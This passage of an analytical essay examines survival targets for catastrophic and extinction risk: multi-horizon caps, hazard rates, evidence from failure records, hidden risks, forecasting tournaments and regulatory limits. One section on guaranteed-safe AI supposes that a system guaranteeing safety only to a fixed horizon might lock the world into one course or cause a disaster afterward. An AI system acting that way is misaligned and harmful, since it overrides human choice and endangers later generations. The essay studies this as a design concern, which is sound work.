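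Working out V requires a forecast for all future time, which a last horizon lets planners avoid. They would have to use signs they can observe instead. The hazard rate at the last date doesn't work, because the next-century plan's hazard rate is zero until the end of year 100. A better condition would be based on the causes of later danger, such as how much hazardous material remains, whether anyone is monitoring it, and whether people can still reverse earlier decisions. These are imperfect guides to V, but planners can check them when the last date arrives.

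The EPA gives some weight to such considerations. It describes the repository as a passive system, meant to work without anyone's knowledge or care, and argues that the agency's limits would not place undue burdens on future generations or take away their reasonable options. That argument could hold even if the dose projections were wrong, although a leak nobody was watching for would leave people with fewer options than the EPA supposes.

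### Requiring the hazard to fall

A target could instead require the hazard itself to decline. One way is to give each century half the hazard budget of the century before. If the first century's budget is 0.0256, the total over all time is

0.0256 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + …) = 0.0513,

after rounding, so the chance of lasting survival is at least 95%. There is no last horizon, and the planner doesn't have to work out V.

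However, the limits soon become extremely strict. The rule allows a risk of 2.5% in the first century, half of what the single hundred-year cap allows. It allows 1.3% in the second century and only about 0.01% in the ninth. If Ord's best guess is right, natural risk alone would use up the ninth century's allowance. The rule would also forbid a dangerous step in a later century even if that step would end a much larger danger. Letting the planner carry unused allowance forward would help, as it does with yearly limits.

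Nobody alive today can enforce a limit nine centuries from now. Today's planners could only predict that risk will decline under their plan, and the evidence for any prediction that far ahead will be weak. A declining limit is more useful as a direction for each generation to follow, since people can check whether they have left the next century safer than their own.

### A steady danger or a passing one?

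How demanding a long-term target seems depends partly on how people describe the risk. Thorstad, the philosopher who doubts that today's danger is temporary, has objected to the claim that it must be easy to lower the total risk of human extinction by a tiny amount, such as one in 100 million. To lower the risk by that much, the resulting chance of survival must be at least one in 100 million. Over a billion years, that means a cumulative hazard of at most 18.4. Spread evenly over ten million centuries, this is a risk of only about two in a million per century, which many people would find implausibly low.

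One critic replied that the risk needn't be the same in every century, and preferred to think of a dangerous period followed by a safer one. Suppose humanity has a 1% chance of surviving the next thousand years and, if it does, a 0.01% chance of surviving the rest of the billion years. Its overall chance of survival is then one in a million. If people today can affect only the first period, they need only raise its survival probability from 1% to 1.01% to add one in 100 million to the overall chance.

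The two descriptions are more similar than they look, because both require very low risk in the long run. In the critic's example, the risk is about 37% per century for the first thousand years and about one in a million per century after that. The later figure is even lower than the one Thorstad's readers might find implausible, but in the two-stage description the risk doesn't have to be that low yet.

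Thorstad accepts that a single average is a poor guide if risk varies a lot between centuries. But he points out that if technology causes most of the danger and is advancing quickly, such a large fall in risk needs an explanation, and assigning a probability to a safe second stage doesn't provide one. Trammell and Aschenbrenner offer one explanation, that richer societies will spend more on safety. Under their condition for lasting survival, if the hazard rate is high now and never declines, survival over a billion years is practically impossible however well people manage the next century.

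The two-stage picture suggests that a target should include a condition on the state people leave behind at the end of the dangerous period. Thorstad's emphasis on the risk in each period fits better with requiring the risk to decline, because the decline would need evidence in every century, not only when safety is supposed to begin.

### Reasons to let a guarantee end

The problem of the last horizon also came up in online discussion of *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, a proposal to build AI systems with mathematical guarantees about their effects. One participant suggested setting an acceptable level of risk, such as one catastrophe per millennium, but worried that a system might meet it by locking the world into a single course. He proposed time-limited goals as a safeguard. Another participant asked whether this would also remove any guarantee about what happened afterward.

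Everything after the last horizon is left unprotected, unless the system must also leave the world in an acceptable state. A system designed to protect only the next fifty years has no reason to avoid a disaster in year 51, and might cause one if doing so made the first fifty years slightly safer. The second participant also suspected that most ways of keeping the risk of catastrophe very low would be highly undesirable in other respects, since no definition of "catastrophe" covers everything people care about.

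A permanent guarantee could make such a mistake permanent. A shorter guarantee, combined with a condition on the final state, such as people still being able to change course, would let later generations correct the mistake. They might also use that freedom to take risks that a permanent guarantee would have forbidden.

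## Can it be shown that a target is met at every horizon?

A survival target is of little use if nobody can tell whether a plan meets it. The most direct evidence is a record of past years without a failure. Showing that a plan meets targets at several horizons takes a lot of this evidence, and there is almost none for a catastrophe that can happen only once.

### Years without a failure

If many similar units, such as machines, fail independently with the same probability p in any year, the chance of n unit-years without a failure is (1 − p)^n. This chance is below 5% when p is more than about 3/n, because ln(0.05) is almost exactly −3. After n unit-years without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the annual risk is therefore about 3/n.

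*Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends this "rule of three" to surgeons who have never had a disaster with a particular procedure. After 300 operations without one, a surgeon can rule out a risk above 1% per operation, but not a risk of 0.5%.

Ruling out a risk above 0.1% a year takes about 3,000 unit-years without a failure, or about 4,700 with one failure. The table shows the same calculation for each condition of the 1/10/100 target.

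| Condition | Units that must all survive | Years each must last | Unit-years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99.9% over 1 year | 2,995 | 1 | 2,995 |
| 99% over 10 years | 299 | 10 | 2,990 |
| 95% over 100 years | 59 | 100 | 5,900 |

Evidence that a target is met at one horizon may be of little use at another. Even if 59 machines all last a century, their first-year risk could be as high as 5%. Similarly, seeing 2,995 machines all last a year doesn't rule out a high chance of failure in year 50. Unit-years are interchangeable only if the hazard rate is constant. However, under the weaker assumption that the average hazard rises over time, hundred-year evidence also covers the earlier dates.

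*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) states the rule for independent trials, but copies of one design may not be independent. If there is a 1% chance that a shared flaw will make every reactor of one type fail in year 20, a thousand of them could still run for nineteen years without a failure. The rule would then give an upper bound of 0.016% a year, about a sixtieth of the risk each reactor faces in year 20.

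There is only one world in which to observe global catastrophes. A century without one rules out only a constant hazard above 3% a year, which is almost sixty times the average that the hundred-year condition allows. Three thousand years without one would support a figure of 0.1%, but only if the dangers had stayed the same throughout, and a year with medieval technology does not test next year's technology. If the danger is a single experiment that nobody has run before, there is no record at all.

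### When the hazard rate is uncertain

Without a record, planners have to judge the hazard rate, and they may be unsure which of several values is right. For example, they might think a plan has a 90% chance of a constant hazard rate of 0.01% a year and a 10% chance of a constant rate of 1% a year.

| | Risk over 1 year | Risk over 10 years | Risk over 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| If the hazard is 0.01% a year | 0.01% | 0.10% | 1.0% |
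| If the hazard is 1% a year | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63.2% |
| Average, weighted 90 to 10 | 0.11% | 1.04% | 7.2% |
| First-year average extended at a constant rate | 0.11% | 1.08% | 10.3% |

Extending the first-year figure overstates the risk over the century because the averaged hazard rate falls from 0.109% a year at the start to 0.049% at the end. The average falls because survival is evidence for the lower rate, not because the plan becomes safer. If the true rate is 1% a year, a catastrophe will probably happen during the century, so survival to year 100 reduces the chance that the rate is 1% from 10% to about 4%.

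Frank Proschan showed in 1963 that any mixture of different constant hazards has a falling hazard rate. He was trying to explain why the air-conditioning systems in a fleet of jets seemed, from pooled failure records, to improve with age. Mi (1998), in *A new explanation of decreasing failure rate of a mixture of exponentials*, attributes the fall to the growing share of strong units among those that remain. With only one world, the hazard rate falls because the probability that the world is one of the safer kind rises the longer it survives.

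Inferring the annual risk from the hundred-year risk causes the opposite error. A 7.2% risk over a hundred years is equivalent to a constant 0.075% a year, which would satisfy the one-year condition of 0.1%, but the plan fails that condition and the other two.

The plan does not meet all three minimum probabilities of survival, even though it is 90% likely to have a hazard rate well within all three limits. It would pass a rule that required only 90% confidence that the rate is within those limits. But the probability of survival also depends on the 10% chance of the higher rate, which accounts for most of the risk. To meet all three conditions, planners would need to be at least 93.6% sure of the lower rate.

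Uncertainty about the rate can also make the averaged hazard fall while the true hazard rises. If both possible rates doubled steadily over the century, the averaged rate would still end lower than it began, at about 0.069% a year. Planners who know that a danger is growing therefore can't assume that their averaged hazard grows too, and meeting the hundred-year condition may no longer guarantee that they meet the first-year one.

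Restating the target every year adds another complication. The original plan, with its two constant rates, fails the one-year condition today but would pass it after a little over ten years without a catastrophe. Changing the verdict would be a reasonable response to that evidence, but it would not mean that the planners had reduced the danger.

### Extrapolating from a population's past

Kindvall and Gärdenfors, who proposed reference lines for the Red List, also found that inferring long-run extinction risk from summary figures instead of the full risk curve can produce huge errors.

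Species with the same average time to extinction can have different risks of dying out within a given period. For example, three species might each have an average of 200 years left. The first has a constant hazard rate, the second is certain to die out in year 200, and the third has an even chance of dying out either now or in year 400. Their risks of extinction over the next century are 39%, zero and 50%, respectively.

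A full risk curve requires a model, which analysts have to estimate from limited data. In *Confidence Intervals for Extinction Risk*, Hakoyama (2025) asks how much data is enough. The paper's "w-z method" calculates an extinction probability and its confidence interval from a series of population counts.

The method assumes that the logarithm of population size follows a random walk with a steady trend μ and steady variability σ. A species counts as extinct when its population first falls to some threshold, such as one individual. If the population starts far enough above the threshold, the risk by time t depends almost entirely on

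w = (x + μt) / (σ√t),

where x is the logarithm of the present population divided by the threshold. The top of the fraction is how far above the threshold the population should be at time t, on a log scale, and the bottom is the typical size of random fluctuations by then. The risk is about 0.1% at w = 3, 50% at w = 0 and 99.9% at w = −3. (A second quantity, z, reverses the sign of the trend and matters mainly for fast-growing populations.)

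Errors in the estimated trend make w uncertain by about √(t/L), where L is the number of years the counts cover. With ten years of counts and a hundred-year horizon, this uncertainty is 3.2, so a 95% interval extends about 6.2 in each direction. If the estimate is w = 1, which corresponds to a 16% risk, the true risk could be almost anything from 0 to 100%. But if the estimate is w = 10, the risk is below 0.01% even at the pessimistic end of the interval. Uncertainty about σ widens both intervals but doesn't change this contrast.

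Hakoyama finds that population counts covering only 10–20% of the horizon can be enough to show that extinction risk is below 10%, if the true risk is very small. As the true risk approaches 10%, a longer record is needed, and no record is long enough if the risk is 10% or higher. Very high risks are also easy to recognize.

In 2000, John Fieberg and Stephen Ellner had reached a seemingly opposite conclusion, that reliable forecasts extend only 10–20% as far ahead as the record extends back. A hundred-year forecast would then require 500 to 1,000 years of counts. Hakoyama attributes the disagreement to the worst uncertainty being confined to intermediate risks. A plan that only just meets a survival target is therefore the hardest to verify, and a planner who has to prove compliance needs a risk well below the limit.

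Hakoyama tested the method on simulated data for 2,688 combinations of conditions. The intervals missed the true risk 5.3% of the time on average, close to the intended 5%, while some older methods did much worse. The simulated data came from the same random-walk model that the method uses, so the test is good evidence that the intervals are calculated correctly, but it can't show that real populations behave as the model assumes.

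The paper's real example is the Japanese eel, which IUCN lists as Endangered because of its decline. Using Japanese harvests of older eels from 1957 to 2020, Hakoyama estimates a decline of nearly 6% a year but an extinction risk of only about 4 in 100 million over the next century. The upper end of the interval for that risk is 0.4%, far below the 10% threshold in criterion E.

The eel looks safe over a century because such a large population takes a long time to disappear. If the same trend continued, the model would give a risk of about one in three by year 200 and nearly 90% by year 250. The year-200 estimate would also be almost worthless, because its interval would run from nearly zero to nearly 100%. A model can therefore give reliable evidence at one horizon even if it is very uncertain at another.

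The model leaves out density dependence, the effect of crowding on growth. Hakoyama tested weak effects of this kind, along with counting errors and runs of good or bad years, and the eel's classification stayed the same. According to the paper, rare catastrophes and sudden changes in how a population behaves would need separate checks. The chance of a new disease could easily be higher than 4 in 100 million. Hakoyama's later summary, *Can extinction risk be reliably estimated even with limited data?*, limits the claim about short records to this random-walk model.

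### Dangers missing from the calculation

Engineers' risk models have a similar gap, so Dezfuli and colleagues proposed a safety margin for dangers that nobody has identified. In *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks*, Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett use past accidents to estimate the size of this gap in new systems.

Their main example is the space shuttle. After both fatal accidents, analysts used what they had learned to reconstruct the risk on each earlier flight, and put the chance of losing the crew on the first at about 1 in 12. Before the 25th flight, which destroyed *Challenger*, the risk was about five times what a detailed analysis at the time would have found. Before the 87th, it was still about three times what such an analysis would have found. Actual early estimates varied even more. In 1982 one company put the risk at between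 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000, and a year later another put it at about 1 in 35.

Unmanned rockets also tend to be most dangerous when they are new. For systems introduced between 1957 and 1998, 28% of the first five launches failed, compared with about 7% of all launches. Some of this difference came from engineers reducing dangers they already knew about, so surprises don't explain all of it.

For nuclear reactors, Benjamin and colleagues compare a 1975 prediction of one core melt per 20,000 reactor-years with the worldwide record of three accidents in about 15,000 reactor-years (Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima). The actual rate was about four times the predicted one. This evidence is weaker than the shuttle evidence because the prediction was for American reactors and there were only three accidents. Even if the predicted rate had been correct worldwide, the chance of three or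 more accidents would have been about 4%.

As a rough guide, Benjamin and colleagues suggest assuming that a new system's hidden risk about equals its known risk if its builders put safety first and use familiar technology. For a novel, complex system built under heavy pressure to save time or money, they suggest assuming that the hidden risk is four times the known risk, or up to nine times in extreme cases. They consider no margin for hidden risk necessary after at least 125 flights or similar trials, if the risk has levelled off.

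Hidden risks of this kind can change which horizon's target is hardest to meet. The table illustrates this with a plan that has a constant known hazard and a hidden hazard that starts four times as high and halves every ten years. It lists the highest known hazard that each condition of the 1/10/100 target would allow.

| Condition | No hidden risk | With hidden risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 0.100% a year | 0.021% a year |
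| 10 years | 0.1005% a year | 0.026% a year |
| 100 years | 0.0513% a year | 0.033% a year |

Hidden risk changes which condition sets the limit, from the hundred-year condition to the one-year condition. Planners would then have to show that the known risk is about a fifth of the 0.1% that the one-year condition appears to allow. NASA's safety advisory panel gave a similar warning in 2014 about a new rocket and crew capsule, saying that the actual risk could be well above the calculated figure, "especially during early operations".

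The hidden hazard in this example falls because people find and correct flaws. In the programmes that Benjamin and colleagues studied, the chance of losing a vehicle halved about every 40 flights, as engineers dealt with each cause of failure after it appeared. Nobody can learn this way from a catastrophe that ends everything. Planners would have to rely on tests and near misses instead, and the hidden hazard might fall much more slowly or not at all.

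### Forecasts for several dates

When planners have neither a failure record nor a trusted model, they can ask people for probabilities at several dates. The Forecasting Research Institute did this in 2022 with its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. The 169 participants were experts on particular dangers and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions, mostly about short-term politics and economics. They could revise their forecasts until the end of October.

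Hadshar, who summarized the tournament's AI results with the institute, gives the median forecasts for human extinction, which the tournament defined as a population below 5,000. These probabilities can be converted into cumulative hazards, and the hazard rate for each period is then the increase in cumulative hazard divided by the number of years. For example, the AI experts' forecasts for 2030 and 2050 give (0.01106 − 0.00020)/20, or 0.054% a year.

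| Median forecast | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 | Annual hazard to 2030 | Annual hazard 2030–2050 | Annual hazard 2050–2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, any cause | 0.01% | 0.3% | 1% | 0.0012% | 0.015% | 0.014% |
| Superforecasters, AI only | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% | 0.00001% | 0.0015% | 0.0070% |
| AI experts, AI only | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% | 0.0024% | 0.054% | 0.039% |

All three hazard rates rise steeply after 2030. Someone who knew only the superforecasters' 1% for 2100 and assumed a constant rate would estimate a risk of about 0.1% by 2030, ten times their actual forecast. Extending their 2030 forecast at a constant rate would give about 0.1% by 2100, a tenth of their forecast for that year.

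One possible reason for the rise is the timing of advanced AI, since much of the tournament's debate about AI was over whether sufficiently advanced systems would exist in time. In a survey afterwards, superforecasters raised their median estimate of extinction by 2100 from 0.225% for AI alone to 1% for any cause when told to assume that AI would be able to replace human labour by 2070.

If the last hazard rate in each row continued after 2100, every row would meet the 1/10/100 target. But median risk can be much lower than average risk. If nine in ten forecasters estimated a constant hazard rate of 0.01% a year and the tenth estimated 1%, their median risk over a century would be 1%, but their average would be 7.2%, the same as for the plan with the uncertain hazard rate. The medians for different dates may also come from different people, so the hazard rates in the table may not match any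 one forecaster's view.

*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that four months of discussion barely changed either side's views in the tournament, even though participants had incentives to share their best arguments. In a separate panel of 22 people that the Forecasting Research Institute chose for their disagreement about AI, the concerned group put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptical group put it at 0.12%. The concerned group's figure far exceeds what the hundred-year condition allows, while the sceptical group's is well within it. Neither figure shows how much of the risk comes early, so they can't replace the tournament's forecasts for several dates.

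Early results give little reason to prefer the superforecasters' risk estimates or the experts'. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers 38 of the tournament's questions that have been resolved. The two groups were about equally accurate overall, and participants' accuracy was almost uncorrelated with their long-term risk estimates. Both groups underestimated AI progress. Superforecasters gave an average probability of 9.7% to the results that AI systems later achieved on four benchmarks, and experts gave 24.6%. If dangerous systems also arrive sooner than participants expected, some of the risk they assigned to later decades belongs in earlier ones, where the target allows less risk.

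Outcomes after 2030 would come too late to use for scoring, so for those dates the tournament rewarded participants partly for predicting what others would forecast. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) describes the difficulty as slow feedback on accuracy and a lack of good substitutes for long-run outcomes. Humanity's survival to 2030 will barely test the extinction forecasts, because the superforecasters gave it a 99.99% chance and even a forecaster who expected a 1% risk of extinction would have given it 99%.

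## Are the chosen horizons and probabilities arbitrary?

The tournament's organizers could have asked about 2035 and 2090 instead of 2030 and 2100 with little harm, but changing a date in a survival target can change which plans are allowed. A single-horizon cap requires choosing two numbers, a probability and a horizon, and a target with n horizons requires choosing 2n. If nobody can explain why the numbers are 95% and 100 years rather than 94% and 80 years, a planner whose plan narrowly fails has some reason to complain.

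### Two plans that change places

Suppose plan A carries a 1% risk in its first year and none afterwards, while plan B carries a 0.03% risk every year.

| Horizon | Risk under plan A | Risk under plan B |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 1% | 0.30% |
| 30 years | 1% | 0.90% |
| 40 years | 1% | 1.19% |
| 100 years | 1% | 2.96% |

B is safer up to year 33 and A is safer from year 34, so B ranks first at a 30-year horizon and A ranks first at a 40-year horizon.

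If the percentage stays the same, a later date only makes a cap stricter, so moving the date alone can't swap which plan is allowed. Changing both numbers slightly can swap them: a cap of 0.95% over 30 years permits only B, and a cap of 1.1% over 40 years permits only A. It would be hard to justify choosing one of these caps over the other.

The two plans' risks are almost equal near the crossing point, so choosing a 30-year or a 40-year horizon makes little difference. The choice between ten years and a hundred matters more, because A is about three times as risky as B over ten years, while B is about three times as risky as A over a hundred. Plan B meets the 1/10/100 target and A fails it because of its first-year risk, although A has slightly more expected catastrophe-free years in the century (99.0 compared with 98.5).

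Changing the horizon can reverse the ranking of two plans only if their survival curves cross. When the curves cross, planners can report the crossing date instead of defending one horizon. People can then debate whether the next three decades deserve more protection than the century as a whole.

### The cliff

Any limit also has a sharp cutoff. Suppose the cap is 5% over a century, and one plan would save $1 million at a 4.9% risk while another would save $1 billion at a 5.1% risk. The cap permits only the first. Raising the risk from 4.7% to 4.9% carries no penalty, but an equal increase from 4.9% to 5.1% is forbidden however much money it would save.

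Most risk estimates aren't accurate enough to tell 4.9% from 5.1%. Planners who want the most beneficial plan that passes will also tend to choose one near the limit, and some of those plans will have passed only because somebody underestimated their risk.

The UK's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) makes the cutoff less abrupt by using two limits with a wide band between them. Stanley, Nicholls and colleagues (2018), in *Risk tolerability targets; misconceived, misunderstood and misapplied*, give these limits for one person's annual risk of death. A risk above 1 in 1,000 for a worker, or 1 in 10,000 for a member of the public, is intolerable. A risk below 1 in a million is "broadly acceptable", and companies needn't spend more on reducing it. A risk between the limits must be as low as reasonably practicable, a standard much like NASA's for spacecraft. HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions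 in COMAH* traces the three regions to a 1992 document on nuclear power stations.

A factory below the upper limit must still reduce risk as far as is reasonably practicable, so it gains less by passing than it would under a plain cap. The upper limit is still a sharp cutoff, and deciding what is reasonably practicable takes further judgement. But crossing the lower limit changes little, because a factory that has reached it should already have made the cheap improvements.

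### Safety first and chance constraints

Economists have argued about rules of this kind since 1952, when A. D. Roy proposed his "safety-first" criterion for investors and Harry Markowitz published his own theory of investment. According to *Comment* (1974), a note in a finance journal, Markowitz's investor maximizes expected utility, while Roy's wants to survive economically and so chooses the investments with the lowest probability of disaster.

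A survival cap limits the probability of catastrophe instead of minimizing it. This form comes from operations research. In *Chance-Constrained Programming* (1959), Charnes and Cooper developed it for industrial planning over time. Under their approach, described in *Deterministic Equivalents for Optimizing and Satisficing under Chance Constraints* (1963), a plan may violate a requirement as long as the probability of doing so stays within a stated limit.

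One criticism of safety first is that it ignores how bad a disaster is. Chiu, Wong and Li found in *Roy's Safety-First Portfolio Principle in Financial Risk Management of Disastrous Events* (2012) that investors who only minimize the probability of disaster, without Roy's added condition on expected wealth, may borrow heavily to gamble. For example, an investor who has $50 and needs $100 may do best under this rule to bet everything on doubling the money, because finishing with $49 is as much of a failure as finishing with nothing.

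Jansen and colleagues (2000), in *Portfolio selection with limited downside risk*, see some sense in treating all returns below a certain level as equally bad if any of them would leave too little to live on. This reasoning applies better to extinction than to most financial losses, because extinction has no milder form.

Critics who prefer expected utility would assign a value to the catastrophe instead of limiting its probability. Each additional percentage point of risk would then lower expected utility by the same amount, with no sudden jump at a threshold.

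In *Catastrophe avoidance and risk aversion*, Ayres and Sandilya (1986) object that this method, as usually practised, limits how much utility anyone may give up to reduce the risk of a catastrophe, so it can recommend policies that fail to avoid catastrophes even when avoiding them would take a fairly small sacrifice. For instance, if a catastrophe means a utility of zero, removing a 1% risk is worth at most about 1% of the utility people would otherwise have. It isn't obvious that this limit is a mistake, since someone who would give up more may be counting a loss that the calculation left out, such as the lives of later generations.

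### When a free test has negative value

Probability limits can also make information look harmful. Suppose a project pays $10 million in advance and has a 4% chance of containing a flaw that would certainly cause a catastrophe. A 5% cap allows the planners to go ahead and collect the money.

Suppose the planners can run a free test that always finds the flaw if it exists. If the test finds the flaw, the risk becomes 100% and the cap forbids the project. Otherwise, the risk is zero and the project continues. The test lowers the planners' expected income to $9.6 million, so by that measure it is worth minus $0.4 million. A test that finds the flaw only half the time is worth minus $0.2 million. The planners would therefore prefer to have no test, and would choose the less reliable test over the perfect one.

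Blau (1974), in *Stochastic Programming and Decision Analysis*, gave an example of this pattern that started a long dispute. *A Comment on Blau's Dilemma in "Stochastic Programming" and Bayesian Decision Analysis* criticizes Blau for drawing broad philosophical conclusions without working them out. Another economist tried to remove the problem with a utility function, but *Response to "Use of Sample Information in Stochastic Recourse and Chance-Constrained Programming Models"* argues that this solves a different problem and does not refute Blau's example. Nau, in *Blau's Dilemma Revisited*, uses a numerical example to show how hard it is to explain the value of information when the rule is a probability limit.

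*Decision Problems Under Risk and Chance Constrained Programming* goes further and calls such limits "seriously deficient as a modeling technique". It argues that they are worse than models that include the cost of correcting a failure. That argument has less force for extinction, because extinction can't be corrected.

The test in the example looks harmful because the planners apply the cap again after seeing the result. If they applied it only once, before the test, a plan to go ahead whatever the result would still have a 4% risk and pass. They could then proceed even after finding the flaw, which is much worse than skipping the test. Both ways of applying the cap lead to absurd results because the planners' measure of success puts no value on avoiding the catastrophe. A survival cap is therefore a poor substitute for caring about the risk, though it may work as a limit on planners who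 already care about it.

### Robustness and accountability

The engineer Yakov Ben-Haim offers a defence of thresholds that doesn't require exact probabilities. Ben-Haim (2020), in *Lecture Notes on Robust-Satisficing Behavior*, recommends choosing the option that could tolerate the largest error in its estimates and still meet a requirement. For a cap on risk, the simplest measure of robustness is

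(cap − estimated risk) / typical error.

Suppose plan C has an estimated risk of 2% with a typical error of 1 percentage point, and plan D has an estimated risk of 3% with a typical error of half a point.

| Cap | Robustness of C | Robustness of D | More robust plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3 | 4 | D |
| 3.5% | 1.5 | 1 | C |

Ben-Haim proves that if the errors follow distributions of the same basic shape, the more robust option is also more likely to meet the requirement, even if nobody knows the shape. He suggests this is why many animals seem to look for a reliable supply of food rather than the largest one.

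An animal needs a certain amount of energy to survive the night, so its requirement is a real threshold. No comparable change occurs when a risk reaches 5%. In the example, the preferred plan changes when the cap passes 4%, so this defence depends on a threshold that planners have to justify some other way.

Another difficulty arises when the uncertain quantity is itself a probability. If the estimates are as likely to be too high as too low, the errors average out, and C offers a 98% chance of survival compared with 97% for D, even though D is more likely to comply with the 5% cap. Robustness is a better guide when errors mostly go one way, as they did with the hidden dangers of new spacecraft.

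Accountability is a simpler defence. An expected-utility calculation depends on the value assigned to a catastrophe, and planners can adjust that value until their favourite plan wins. A limit published before anyone knows which plans it will exclude is harder to manipulate. HSE first published its nuclear limits because Sir Frank Layfield, who led the public inquiry into the Sizewell B power station, recommended it in 1986. He wanted a document on which "public, expert and Parliamentary opinion could be expressed". Publication gives people a definite number to challenge, though it doesn't make the number correct. It is also a reason not to change the number too often, as with the Red List's thresholds.

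### Choosing fewer numbers

Planners can make fewer choices by deriving the whole target from a benchmark, such as the natural extinction risk. Ord's best guess is that this risk is about 0.01% per century. A rule that human activity may at most double it would allow another 0.01%, about 1/500 of what the 1/10/100 target allows over a century.

Even if a limit is set as a multiple of background risk, someone has to choose the multiple. Under the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's safety goals, a nuclear power plant should add no more than 0.1% to its neighbours' existing risk of death from accidents or cancer. The choice of background can also be controversial, as it was when the EPA based a proposed limit for Yucca Mountain on natural radiation in Colorado. And people who can't avoid a natural danger might not accept an equal one from a power plant.

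The constant-hazard benchmark needs only an annual rate, so nobody has to choose any dates. Using it still involves a judgement about timing, because it gives every year the same risk allowance. At a rate of 0.05%, plan B always stays above the benchmark, and plan A stays below it until about year 20.

The dates, though not the probabilities, can also come from the time it takes to correct a mistake. If planners review a plan every five years and need ten more to remove a danger they find, the danger could last fifteen years. Over that period, A's risk is 1% and B's is 0.45%. This is a good reason to prefer B if people could remove its remaining danger by then. If they couldn't, the hundred-year comparison, which favours A, would matter more. The FAA's limit on hidden faults between inspections follows a similar idea.

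### What each condition costs

If planners can't derive a number, they can at least calculate the shadow price of the condition that uses it, which is the amount they would save per unit of hazard by loosening the condition slightly.

The earlier plan has a hazard of 0.03 in the first decade and 0.04 over the next nine. Removing 0.01 of hazard costs $10 million in the first decade and $2 million later. In the table, the hundred-year requirement stays at 95% survival while the ten-year requirement varies.

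| Ten-year requirement | Total cost | Shadow price of ten-year condition, per 0.01 | Shadow price of hundred-year condition, per 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | $20.0 million | $10 million | $0 |
| 98% | $11.6 million | $8 million | $2 million |
| 97% | $3.7 million | $0 | $2 million |

Under the 99% requirement, the planners pay $10 million for each 0.01 of early hazard they remove, or about $1 billion per catastrophe avoided. They also pass up later reductions that would cost only $200 million per catastrophe avoided, because their plan already meets the hundred-year condition.

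In this example, an early catastrophe would wipe out about 95 years of the century on average, compared with about 45 for a later one. That could justify paying about twice as much to prevent the early one, but not five times as much. The rest of the difference needs another justification, such as the value of having time to learn. If there isn't one, the planners should loosen the ten-year condition or tighten the hundred-year one. If the catastrophe is human extinction, even $1 billion is a very low price, which suggests that the whole target is too loose.

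Shadow prices are less useful for all-or-nothing choices, such as whether to run an experiment, because loosening the limit slightly may not change the decision. Chiu and colleagues also found that the usual method for calculating shadow prices can fail in Roy's problem.

### One in 10,000 of what?

Borrowing a number from another industry is difficult because published limits use different units, and the same figure can mean very different things. HSE's upper limit for the public is 1 in 10,000 *per year*. The EPA generally aims to keep the cancer risk from industrial air pollution below 1 in 10,000 *per lifetime* for the most exposed person. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Safety criteria* for commercial rockets sets a limit of 1 in 10,000 expected casualties among the whole public *per launch*, with a separate limit of 1 in a million for any one person.

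To compare the limits for individuals, we can spread lifetime risk evenly over 70 years, a period the Open University mentions in its teaching material on risk. For the launch limit, we also have to assume how many launches a person is exposed to.

| Limit for one person | Risk per year | Risk over 70 years |
|---|---|---|
| UK public, upper limit | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 143 |
| US air pollution | 1 in 700,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
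| US rockets, 1 launch a year | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 14,300 |
| US rockets, 100 launches a year | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 143 |

The comparison is rough because one limit covers death, another cancer and the third any serious injury. Still, if someone is exposed to the maximum risk from one launch a year, HSE would call their risk broadly acceptable. At a hundred launches a year, their risk is at the edge of what HSE would call intolerable.

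Limits differ even when expressed in the same units. Water Power Magazine's *Tolerable loss of life criteria from various organisations* lists figures from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in a million lives a year. The Dutch limit, for example, is deliberately ten times stricter for new facilities than for existing ones, but not all of the variation is deliberate. Stanley and colleagues find that chemical companies often justify their own targets poorly and confuse the risk to one person with the risk to a group.

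How regulators divide a risk limit can matter as much as its size. An older version of the US launch rule allowed 30 expected casualties per million launches from each of three dangers (debris, toxic gas and blast). The present rule allows 100 per million launches for all three together. The totals are almost the same, but a launch with a debris risk of 60 per million and no other danger would have failed the old rule and would pass the new one.

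Regulators partly agree on ratios. HSE tolerates ten times as much risk for workers as for the public, and the US launch rule also allows ten times as much for people doing essential work near the launch site.

None of these limits extends easily to extinction. HSE regards an accident that kills 50 or more people as intolerable if it is expected more than once in 5,000 years, and its guidance halves the tolerable frequency each time the number of deaths doubles. Extending that line to eight billion deaths would allow one extinction every 800 billion years. Ord's estimate of natural extinction risk alone is about 800,000 times higher than that limit.

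### Do more horizons make a target less arbitrary?

Planners do not have to choose each number in a multi-horizon target separately. If they derive all the minimum probabilities from a single constant rate, a hundred conditions involve hardly more choice than one.

Planners can't avoid choosing several numbers by setting one probability for meeting all the conditions together. *Chance Constrained Programming with Joint Constraints* studies this approach for requirements in general, but here surviving a hundred years includes surviving one and ten, so the target would become a single-horizon cap again.

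Adding a few widely spaced horizons can make exact dates matter more. The year-eleven plan, with a 4.9% risk in year 11, meets the 1/10/100 target but would fail if the ten-year horizon moved to year 11. Under the hundred-year cap alone, moving that risk by a year makes no difference. The dates matter here because the total risk allowed jumps from 1% to 5% just after year 10.

Setting many horizons along a smooth curve largely removes this problem. If ten evenly spaced conditions follow the constant-hazard benchmark for a 5% risk per century, the largest jump within the century is about 0.5 percentage points. With a condition every year, it is about 0.05 points. However, each extra condition adds another cliff and may be redundant or conflict with the others.

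Planners who use a smooth curve instead of choosing dates still have to choose the curve's shape, and that choice can determine whether plan A or plan B is allowed. The constant-hazard benchmark permits B and rejects A. A benchmark that allowed a 1% risk at the start and none afterwards would permit A and reject B from year 34.
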